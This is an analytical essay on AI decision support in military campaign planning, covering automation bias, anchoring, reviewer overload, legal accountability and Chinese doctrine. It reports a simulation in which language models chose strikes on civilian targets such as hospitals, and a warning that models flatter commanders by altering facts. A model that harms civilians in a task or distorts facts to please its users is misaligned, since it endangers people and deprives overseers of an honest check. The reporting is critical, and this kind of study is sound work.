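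The staff can sometimes test an idea during the campaign before the commander commits the whole force. In one variant of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep thinking between experiments, and it began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Planners can do the same. If the silent division is withdrawing, scouts should find it digging in on the hills by day five, and the airborne brigade could wait for their report before seizing the bridges. Waiting would delay the task force by a day, which it may need to take Maren before the reinforcements arrive.

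## Whether a support tool remains one in use

Nobody can prove in advance that a campaign plan will work, so most armies leave the final choice to an officer and classify the machine as decision support. That classification is accurate only if the officer who formally makes the final choice also makes the decision in practice.

Influence over a commander's decision can shift from officers to software in four ways: the software selects the options the commander sees, the staff stay too close to its first answer, officers short of time approve its output without properly reviewing it, and officers lose skills they stop using. In controlled experiments, military personnel have been fairly good at rejecting bad advice that they could check at a glance. A campaign plan is much harder to check, and the most direct evidence about military plans comes from a single war game.

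### Options that never reach the commander

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own knowledge or contrary evidence. A commander with this bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. An article in War on the Rocks describes a different problem, the "triage trap," in which the commander never sees the better options. Careful thought can protect a commander against automation bias but not against the triage trap.

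Suppose the software at Maren discards every plan in which a unit might have to fight alone for more than two days. This rule eliminates the airborne seizure of the bridges, so the commander receives three well-developed plans for destroying them. The commander can study and question all three for hours, but every one destroys bridges that the task force needs for its advance inland. Whoever wrote the two-day rule had probably never heard of Maren, yet made the most important decision.

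Human staffs leave options out too. A chief of staff who distrusts airborne operations could produce the same three plans, but the commander could ask what the staff had rejected and why. A commander using software can find this out only if its designers made it keep a record of the plans it discarded.

Selection can also widen what a staff considers. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College monograph, begins with software that flags a group of armored vehicles as unusual because they are too spread out to defend and too irregular to attack. Soldiers who might have dismissed the formation as noise suggest it is a feint or is guarding something valuable. They then search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either explanation. In Pfaff's account, AI influences their judgments by "shaping what people see, what they notice, and how they assess plausibility."

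### Software that favors one national tradition

Planning software may also favor one school of military thought over others. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sookermany and Slensvik, both Norwegian officers who teach operational art, describe three traditions that coexist in Western planning. The table applies their descriptions to Maren.

| Tradition | How planners reach a decision | What it might suggest at Maren |
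|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American | Break the enemy's strength down into capabilities, needs and weak points, then attack the decisive ones | The inland divisions need the bridges, so attack the bridges |
| German | Judge where to concentrate as the situation changes, and trust subordinates to use openings | Land with a loose plan and put the main effort wherever the enemy proves weak |
| Soviet | Treat the campaign as a system and keep up pressure through its whole depth | Attack the port, bridges and inland depots together, with fresh forces ready to follow |

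Sookermany and Slensvik argue that AI fits the Anglo-American tradition best. Pattern recognition, network mapping and predictive models are forms of analysis, while a commander's sense of an opportunity is hard to represent as data. They worry that planners will gradually pay more attention to what the software can represent. The method may also fail against an enemy with a different tradition. Chinese doctrine, for example, emphasizes disrupting the opponent's whole system, so an American-style search for China's decisive points could produce a convincing list of points that matter little to Chinese commanders.

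Their evidence comes from teaching. Student teams that followed the standard procedure quickly converged on similar analyses and courses of action. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem, for example by asking how the enemy's leaders understood risk, reached "markedly different conclusions" about what the operation had to achieve. Sookermany and Slensvik do not report how many teams took part or whether the different conclusions led to better plans. They observed how a template affects a staff, and they extend this to AI by analogy.

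A language model may be less confined to one tradition than they fear, because its training text includes German and Soviet theorists as well as American manuals. The staff at Maren could ask it for one plan from each tradition and have all three in a few minutes, which few officers trained in a single school could match. But someone has to think to ask, and if an army has built the system around its own templates, all three plans may follow the American tradition.

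### The War College game of July 18, 2025

The Army War College saw a team fix on an AI tool's first answer during a war game on July 18, 2025. The game was part of a course for theater army staff officers and centered on US Army Pacific, which commands the Army's forces in that region. The team had Donovan, a tool from Scale AI. The organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of lessons from earlier experiments, but the players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

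The players based their thinking on Donovan's plan and took thirty minutes to realize that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode stifled the team's creativity, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The team made two mistakes. The first was anchoring: they started from Donovan's plan and adjusted it too little, as people also do with a general's first idea. The second was automation bias in the strict sense, which the player's remark shows, because the team already had evidence that the plan would fail. Better software would have prevented the original error, since a program can easily check a plan against a list of supplies, but it would not have made the players more likely to notice a different kind of error.

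One team and one remark are too little evidence to show how common either mistake is. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how teams without AI performed, and officers working without AI also write plans their supplies cannot support.

Researchers have measured anchoring more precisely in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, compared people's own assessments with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's advice. The measure is

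weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.51, so people moved about halfway toward the AI's advice. They did so whether it made their estimate better or worse, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

Suppose the staff at Maren estimates that the division will need eight days to take the city after landing on day four, and the software estimates five. A weight of 0.5 gives six and a half days, so the staff would expect the city to fall between day ten and day eleven instead of on day twelve. If eight days was correct, the commander would expect the division to finish soon after the reinforcements arrive, when it would actually face two days of fighting with them at its back.

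Moving halfway makes sense when the staff and the software are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, because the average of their estimates will usually be better than either alone. This works only if the staff makes its own estimate before seeing the software's. In the July game, the players asked for a complete solution early on, so they had little of their own to average it with.

### When reviewers run out of time

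*When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, an article by the Modern War Institute, describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume, when information arrives quickly, that the machine has already checked the answer, and move on. They may act on a bad recommendation or fail to act because the machine recommended nothing.

The effect of hurried review is easy to calculate. If a machine sends N plans, a share f of them are flawed, and reviewers catch a share c of the flaws, the number of flawed plans that pass is

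N × f × (1 − c)

The table shows what could happen when a team has ten hours to review plans. The figures are illustrative, and they assume that one plan in five is flawed and that reviewers never reject a good plan by mistake.

| Plans to review | Time for each | Share of flaws caught | Flawed plans received | Flawed plans approved | Share of approved plans that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
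| 10 | 60 minutes | 80% | 2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 60 | 10 minutes | 50% | 12 | 6 | 11% |
| 300 | 2 minutes | 20% | 60 | 48 | 17% |

The machine's error rate is the same in every row. Sending reviewers thirty times as many plans leads to 120 times as many approved flaws, because each reviewer has more plans to check and catches a smaller share of the flaws. The last row is not much better than approving everything unread, which would leave 20% of approved plans flawed.

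A more accurate machine may not solve the problem. Pfaff takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a new version cuts the share of flawed plans from 20% to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of the flawed plans instead of 80%. Four in every hundred plans would still get through with flaws. The new version would be safer if reviewers caught more than 20%. How far attention falls in practice is an empirical question. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people missed significantly more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

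Time pressure matters less for the few major decisions in a campaign, so missing options and anchoring are probably greater dangers than haste at the operational level.

### What fielded systems leave to people

The American military's Maven Smart System identifies targets by combining many sources of data with image recognition. Before 2026, twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives these figures and adds that in the war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions, so Maven counts as decision support.

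The pace of the strikes makes it hard to tell how much of the deciding people did. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). That averages about one every 86 seconds, but each decision may have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Critics at a Washington hearing in September still warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

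An American airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows why knowing who made the final decision may explain little. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's role remains unresolved. Even if Petraeus is right, investigators would need to know what that person saw, how long the review took and whether anyone had looked for evidence that the building was a school.

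A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza. Lacey, writing in Small Wars Journal, repeats a report that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the officers who approved individual strikes lost influence mainly to the people who set that level, rather than to the machine.

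A tool can influence a campaign even when officers review every target carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that these systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with success. Shereshevsky (2026) makes a related legal argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many targets. If people identify 100 targets in a year and a machine identifies 50 in a day, that limit disappears. The campaign then becomes far more destructive than anyone chose at the start, even if each strike is lawful and a commander approves each one individually. Shereshevsky presents this as theory,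 and it is unclear whether armies that used AI would have shown more restraint without it.

The Pentagon's Agent Network goes further into planning. Richards and Arrington report that it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and generates the options itself. People still select the targets, but the system does much of the work of deciding what they can choose from, and this creates the triage trap.

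NATO's version of Maven serves headquarters closer to the operational level. The alliance announced in August 2026 that the system was fully operational, after extensive tests across the command that runs its military operations. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Headquarters used it there to improve their picture of the situation and their decision cycle. In that description people make all the decisions, but it does not show how often the software's picture determined the plan.

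### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

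When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The unadjusted figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, but they appear to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

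The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, so one would expect about 524 trials if none were excluded. The analysis covers 516. Distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

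The largest military study of this question used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

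This result is good evidence that soldiers do not trust machines more than people, but weaker evidence that they examine what machines recommend. A hypothetical officer who approved 90% of the strikes proposed by analysts and 80% of those proposed by a machine would trust the machine less, but might not be reading either set of proposals carefully. To test for this, researchers also need to vary whether the recommendation is right.

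The Australian study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels in the style of AI software affected officer cadets' decisions to shoot in simulated combat. The cadets watched short films of a person approaching a soldier, with correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear films or 27 others who saw blurred ones. What the person was carrying mattered much more, and the cadets often shot at someone holding an oddly shaped camera. However, the group that saw blurred films was so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

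*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to the people who plan campaigns. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured only what officers say about trust, and the player in the July game might have given equally sensible answers.

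People outside the military have deferred much more in some studies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, and five of those used online workers who had neither a stake in the answer nor knowledge of the subject. Four others found no automation bias, and all four gave experts tasks that fitted their work.

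Officers are experts with a great deal at stake, so the survey gives some reason for optimism. But the cadets who resisted bad advice could also check the wing against a guide. Planners have no known right answer to check a plan for Maren against, and in the July game a flaw that simple arithmetic could have revealed went unnoticed for half an hour. No published experiment has given experienced planners a mix of sound and flawed campaign plans and measured how many flaws they catch.

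### Skills that officers stop using

Reviewers can catch flaws only while they still know how to plan. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that AI gradually erodes coup d'oeil, which commanders acquire through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own judgments. In their account, officers who habitually defer to software lose this practice, and officers who all use similar software lose the differences in outlook that help a force recognize deception. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also argue that designers build political choices into the software, where commanders may not notice them.

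This argument holds even if the machine is usually right. An officer who has accepted 500 good recommendations has had practice in accepting them, and may be unprepared to reject a bad one. Replacing experienced officers with a new generation could let more flawed plans through, just as cutting review time would. In the example above, if the new officers caught 50% of flaws where their predecessors caught 80%, 10 flawed plans in every 100 would pass instead of 4, even with the full hour to review each plan. The Fort Polk brigade relied on experienced section chiefs to catch its AI's mistakes.

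The evidence for such decay among commanders is limited. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite other research for their claim that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. That figure is far above the rate at West Point, and it measures deference at one moment rather than the loss of a skill over years. Pfaff argues that cognitive skills may decay and be hard to recover, but does not measure this in military planners. An army would have to follow the same officers for several years, and test them without AI, to find out whether their skills decay.

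AI could also give officers more practice than they get now. Few peacetime generals have commanded a campaign, and large exercises are rare and expensive. An officer who fought forty simulated campaigns a year against a capable AI might develop better judgment than earlier generations, if the officer made the plans. The effect on skill therefore depends on whether armies use AI mainly as a training opponent or to do the staff's work.

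### Keeping the choice real

Many who describe these dangers think armies can manage them. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through before consulting AI, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan. They also want officers to "break" models in training, so they have seen the software fail before they depend on it.

The West Point results fit the idea that training helps, but they do not prove it. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public and were much better at recognizing aircraft in practice. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but only an experiment that trained some cadets and not others could show what the training contributed.

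Experiments with civilians have tested other remedies more directly. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), changing how the 180 participants were rewarded significantly reduced their reliance on bad advice. Armies could likewise give officers credit for finding flaws as well as for finishing plans quickly. This would address the triage trap as described in War on the Rocks, an institutional problem that gets worse when headquarters reward speed and apparent certainty.

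*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied prompts that make people reflect before they accept a plan written by AI. The plans were for writing tasks, but participants, like commanders, had to judge whether the AI had taken the right approach. The prompts changed how people evaluated the plans, and their effects on trust and effort varied by prompt. Explanations are a less certain remedy. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed participants' extra reluctance to act on the machine's recommendations. That helps if the recommendations are good, but an army worried about deference would want explanations that make people reject the bad ones.

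Planning without AI at first gives the staff its own plan to compare with the machine's. The July game suggests that a delay alone is not enough. The organizers had discouraged early use, and the players turned to Donovan as soon as they could. A stricter rule would require the staff to write down its own course of action, main assumptions and estimates before anyone opened the software. At Maren, the staff would record that the city will take eight days and that the bridges must survive. If the machine's plan was then based on five days and involved destroying the bridges, the commander would see both disagreements immediately.

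Requiring the software to produce real alternatives would help keep options from being missed. The commander could ask for at least one plan that keeps the bridges, one that does not attack the port, and a list of the options the software discarded. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose similar habits for military academies, including written accounts of a commander's reasoning, teams that challenge it, and practice working without the software. No published trial has tested any of these measures in a campaign headquarters, and each takes time that advocates of machine command say armies will not have.

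An army could measure whether its reviewers are still deciding by having trainers plant known flaws in some of the plans during exercises and count how many the staff catches. The approval rate alone is not enough, because officers who approve 98% of plans may be careless or may have an excellent machine. If the staff caught 40 out of 50 flaws, its true catch rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%. Repeating the test every year, with and without time pressure, would show whether the rate was falling as officers who had learned to plan without AI retired.

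## Whether command must stay human even if machines become creative

Exercises with planted flaws can test whether officers still catch a machine's mistakes. But many officers would want a person in command even if the machine made hardly any mistakes, because they believe a machine should not have the authority to command, however well it plans.

Suppose the task force at Maren employs a retired general as a civilian adviser who plans better than the serving commander. The commander would be wise to listen, but the adviser can't order a battalion to move, because the government gave command to somebody else. An army could treat a creative machine the same way.

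However, the government could recall the adviser to duty and put the adviser in command. Anyone who says that machines may never command therefore has to explain why a government should not appoint a machine too. The usual reasons are that the law requires a responsible person, citizens need somebody to hold to account, and soldiers need to trust whoever risks their lives.

### Legal responsibility for orders

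The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main treaty rules on attacks. Attackers must aim only at military objectives (distinction). They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect (proportionality), and they must take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm (precaution). The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

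*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) points out that these duties bind only people. A language model can neither obey nor break the law. The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack," so it covers planners as well as the officer who gives the order.

Commanders also answer for their subordinates. If they know, or have enough information to conclude, that troops are about to commit a war crime, they must try to prevent it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, uses this doctrine as the legal basis for holding commanders to account when they act on AI's advice. The doctrine fits AI awkwardly because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime. If a machine's plan leads to an unlawful attack, investigators have to look for fault in the people who approved, bought or tested the machine.

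Nobody may be clearly at fault, a situation scholars call a "responsibility gap." Drinkall also describes "agency laundering," in which people distance themselves from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. At Maren, the commander could blame the software, the developer could blame the officer who approved its plan, and the purchasing office could show that it had followed every rule.

This is a good reason to name a person who answers for each order, but a weaker reason to make that person choose the plan. A government could declare that the general who switches the system on answers for everything it does, but convicting that general of a war crime nobody could have foreseen would be unfair and would not teach other generals how to prevent another. Generals deserve blame only if they had enough knowledge and control to act differently.

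### Political accountability for the use of force

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, study how AI could affect a government's decision to go to war. AI might start a war through automated self-defense, or advise the leaders who decide. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will come to see AI as an agent that can bear responsibility, which would let the leaders "off the moral hook." They also think that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on weapons and targeting and neglected the decision to go to war. Campaign planning falls between targeting and that decision, so neither debate covers it well.

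In a democracy, a legislature can summon the commander who left Maren's harbor in ruins, and voters can remove the government that appointed the commander. Dismissing a machine would punish nobody, because it has no career to lose, though its log of calculations might be more complete and more truthful than a general's account from memory. The legislature could still summon the minister who put the machine in charge. Political accountability therefore requires a person at the top, but it does not determine how many lower-level decisions humans must make.

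Erskine and Miller add that language models cannot exercise judgment and do not seek the truth. AI's recent results in mathematics make this claim about ability harder to defend in this general form. Their argument about leaders doesn't depend on it, because a leader can use a machine to avoid responsibility however capable the machine is.

### Soldiers' trust

Soldiers follow orders that may kill them, and many want to know that the person giving the orders has weighed their lives. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, drawing on experience in a Ranger platoon that fought for 27 hours in the Afghan mountains in 2009. Because the argument starts with soldiers shooting the wrong people, it can't rest on human accuracy alone.

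There is little evidence on how far troops would trust a machine's campaign plan. The survey on AI that Lushenko reports covered senior officers, not the soldiers who would carry out an AI's plans. The commander of a joint task force also seldom shares those soldiers' danger. If 400 soldiers would die under a machine's plan for Maren and 500 under the general's, the soldiers might reasonably prefer the machine's. Better machine performance could therefore weaken the argument for human command based on troops' trust, but not the need for a legally and politically responsible person.

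### What current rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

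Suppose a machine designs the whole Maren campaign and decides that the bridges must be destroyed on day three. If a human crew selects the target that day and releases the bombs, the directive has little bearing on the machine's role. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover more of the machine's role, but still not decisions that involve no target, such as where to land.

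The White House's broader *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals," which implies that commanders are people. It also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt, including planning software, to be controllable. But "controllable" means only that people can monitor the system and correct it. A machine that issued orders unless somebody vetoed them could meet this standard, even though people would have delegated the decisions to it.

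The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, but in a passage about civil liberties, privacy and surveillance rather than the quality of plans. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the policy as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A classified annex may contain stricter rules.

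Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would require systems that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." It would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text may not become law. AI companies' limits can also leave planning open to AI. The Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March in a dispute over safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

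The table adds the British, NATO and multinational formulas that The Cove compares, and an understanding on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in 2024.

| Text | What it requires | Does it cover campaign planning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | No, it covers weapon systems |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | Controllable AI and a chain of command made up of individuals | Only in general terms |
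| British defense policy (2024) | Appropriate human oversight, depending on context | Only in general terms |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility | Only in general terms |
| Statement by 42 states (2025) | Meaningful human control | No, it concerns lethal autonomous weapons |
| US–Chinese understanding (2024) | Human decisions on the use of nuclear weapons | No |

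None of these texts forbids a machine from choosing a campaign plan as long as a person remains responsible for it. The US Army's doctrine that only an individual can command comes closer to a ban, but the Army can rewrite its own manuals. Written rules are also an imperfect guide to practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's October finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

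### Which targets language models choose

Drinkall's October 2025 study measured how often language models choose actions that a commander could not lawfully order. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations in a 14-turn air war. Each nation chose up to three of 30 possible actions each turn. These included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, split equally among settings in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

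Each dual-use or civilian strike had a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, on a port as 19 and on a hospital as 210. The last two columns give the average for all dual-use and civilian strikes.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
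|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 | 12 | 23 |

Even Llama struck civilian targets in only about 1.4% of its choices. But the six nations could make up to 252 choices in each simulation, so two-thirds of its simulations included at least one such strike. The harm also grew as the wars went on, which matters for a system that keeps revising a campaign plan. The region made little difference to the civilian strikes.

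The dual-use column is harder to interpret because attacks on a bridge or port can be lawful, and any plan to destroy the bridges at Maren would add to the count. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. No people played, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. All three models are now old. Llama chose significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini, but the study found no reliable difference between GPT-4o and either of them.

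These results concern ability, and a simple list of forbidden targets would prevent the worst choices. But even a model that never struck a hospital couldn't bear a legal duty. Drinkall also argues that when an army chooses a model, it chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, whoever buys the software is partly responsible for the campaign.

### China's official position

China publicly insists on human command while building systems that could take over parts of a commander's job. The official position appears in the *People's Liberation Army Daily* (*PLA Daily*), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces.

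On New Year's Eve 2024, the newspaper published an article arguing that AI is limited by its algorithms and often lacks originality. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reports that the article preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes." Machines would analyze data and suggest actions, but commanders would make the final decisions. The article added that AI cannot take responsibility for its decisions. A more original machine would not overcome this second objection, which concerns whether machines should be allowed to command rather than whether they are able to.

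The Chinese slogan, which reserves planning for people and gives execution to machines, nearly reverses the American approach. Directive 3000.09 keeps human judgment in the use of weapons but leaves open whether people or machines do the planning. The difference is smaller in practice, because even missile defense systems typically rely on human operators for final decisions, according to the same article.

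In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) measured how often the newspaper takes this position. Lim selected about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026, and searched them for phrases such as "the commander decides." The number of articles asserting the commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

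That is a 3.4-fold increase, but the newspaper was also writing much more about AI. Articles mentioning it rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share asserting the commander's authority went from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the claim grew slightly faster than coverage of the subject. Lim cautions that keyword counts measure how often the newspaper uses a framing, and that an official newspaper reflects the institution's commitments, not officers' private beliefs.

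Other articles in the same newspaper have made bolder predictions about AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory from 2023, of which 40 discussed AI in military decision-making. Some writers expected AI first to advise commanders, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions on the battlefield. Some also thought it could surpass most commanders, while others held that people would remain in charge for the foreseeable future. The official line is thus a rule about who has authority, and it coexists with high expectations of what machines will be able to do.

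### Party control and the purges

The Chinese rule also has a political basis, the principle that "the Party commands the gun." According to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the armed forces. A machine with real command authority could issue orders that the Party had not approved. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Chinese navy's newspaper, Zhang (2024) wrote that war must serve politics however far AI develops. Zhang still expected new weapon systems to completely change the human-centered model of control and decision-making.

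Lim found that the *PLA Daily* defends human command on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. This may be mostly a difference in language, because professional arguments can serve political purposes in the Chinese military. For example, they can protect officers from interference by political officials as well as by algorithms.

Fewer of those officers remain at the top of China's armed forces. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two leaders of the commission with substantial operational experience. With five of the six members Xi had appointed in 2022 gone, only Xi and a career disciplinary official who had never commanded troops in the field were left. The Joint Staff Department, which is responsible for operational planning, still had no chief in August.

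Lim sees a contradiction between these removals and a newspaper's claim that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. On Lim's reading, the purges show that Xi distrusts human commanders, and the investment in AI reflects a hope that machines can make up for the loss. Lim draws on Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests and suggested that the leadership may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. But procurement records can't establish Xi's motives, because an army with excellent commanders might buy the same software.

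Lim's second argument is that officers who have seen their superiors purged may overstate their units' readiness, which would give planning software false data. If the logistics section at Maren reports 200 working trucks when only 140 run, the software's supply plan will fall 30% short. Systems that rely on cameras and other sensors are less exposed to this problem. About 340 of the articles Lim studied connect AI with data quality, and others discuss false reporting, but none links the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI would use. Lim acknowledges that censorship could explain this gap.

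False reports would mislead a general too, but the general might know which subordinate tends to exaggerate, and could drive out and count the trucks. That is a practical reason to keep experienced people near the top, though software could do some of the same checking by comparing the reports with fuel use or satellite pictures.

In June 2026, the *PLA Daily* warned about another distortion, in which AI models alter the facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper called this a "severe threat" because such a model may confirm a choice the commander has already made and ignore the alternatives. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which people defer to the machine. The commander keeps full authority but loses an independent check, so insisting that humans make the final decision does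 not solve the problem.

### The laboratory commander

A Chinese "virtual commander" has supreme authority, but only in simulations. Chen reports that a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing built it at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College and described it in a May 2024 paper. It directs large computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces. Outside the laboratory, people still hold command authority at headquarters.

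The team built the system to imitate human commanders' experience, ways of thinking, personalities and even flaws. Imitating flaws makes sense for a realistic opponent or a stand-in for a particular general, but it is an odd way to look for plans no general would think of. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether machines can be original.

The machine's performance is also unknown. Chen gives no win rate and does not say whom it played, how closely it matched the commanders it copied, or whether experienced officers could beat it. The experiment shows that Chinese researchers are willing to study machine command, but not that the machine commands well or that the Party intends to let it command real forces.

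### Could a human answer for a plan that no human understands?

In a scenario from The Cove, an Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide whether to approve a strike recommended by an AI that an ally built. The legal adviser has thirty seconds to speak. The system reports 94% confidence. Even if that figure is accurate, a commander who approves 50 such strikes should expect three to be wrong. The commander remains accountable for the decision, although nobody in the room can fully audit the AI's advice.

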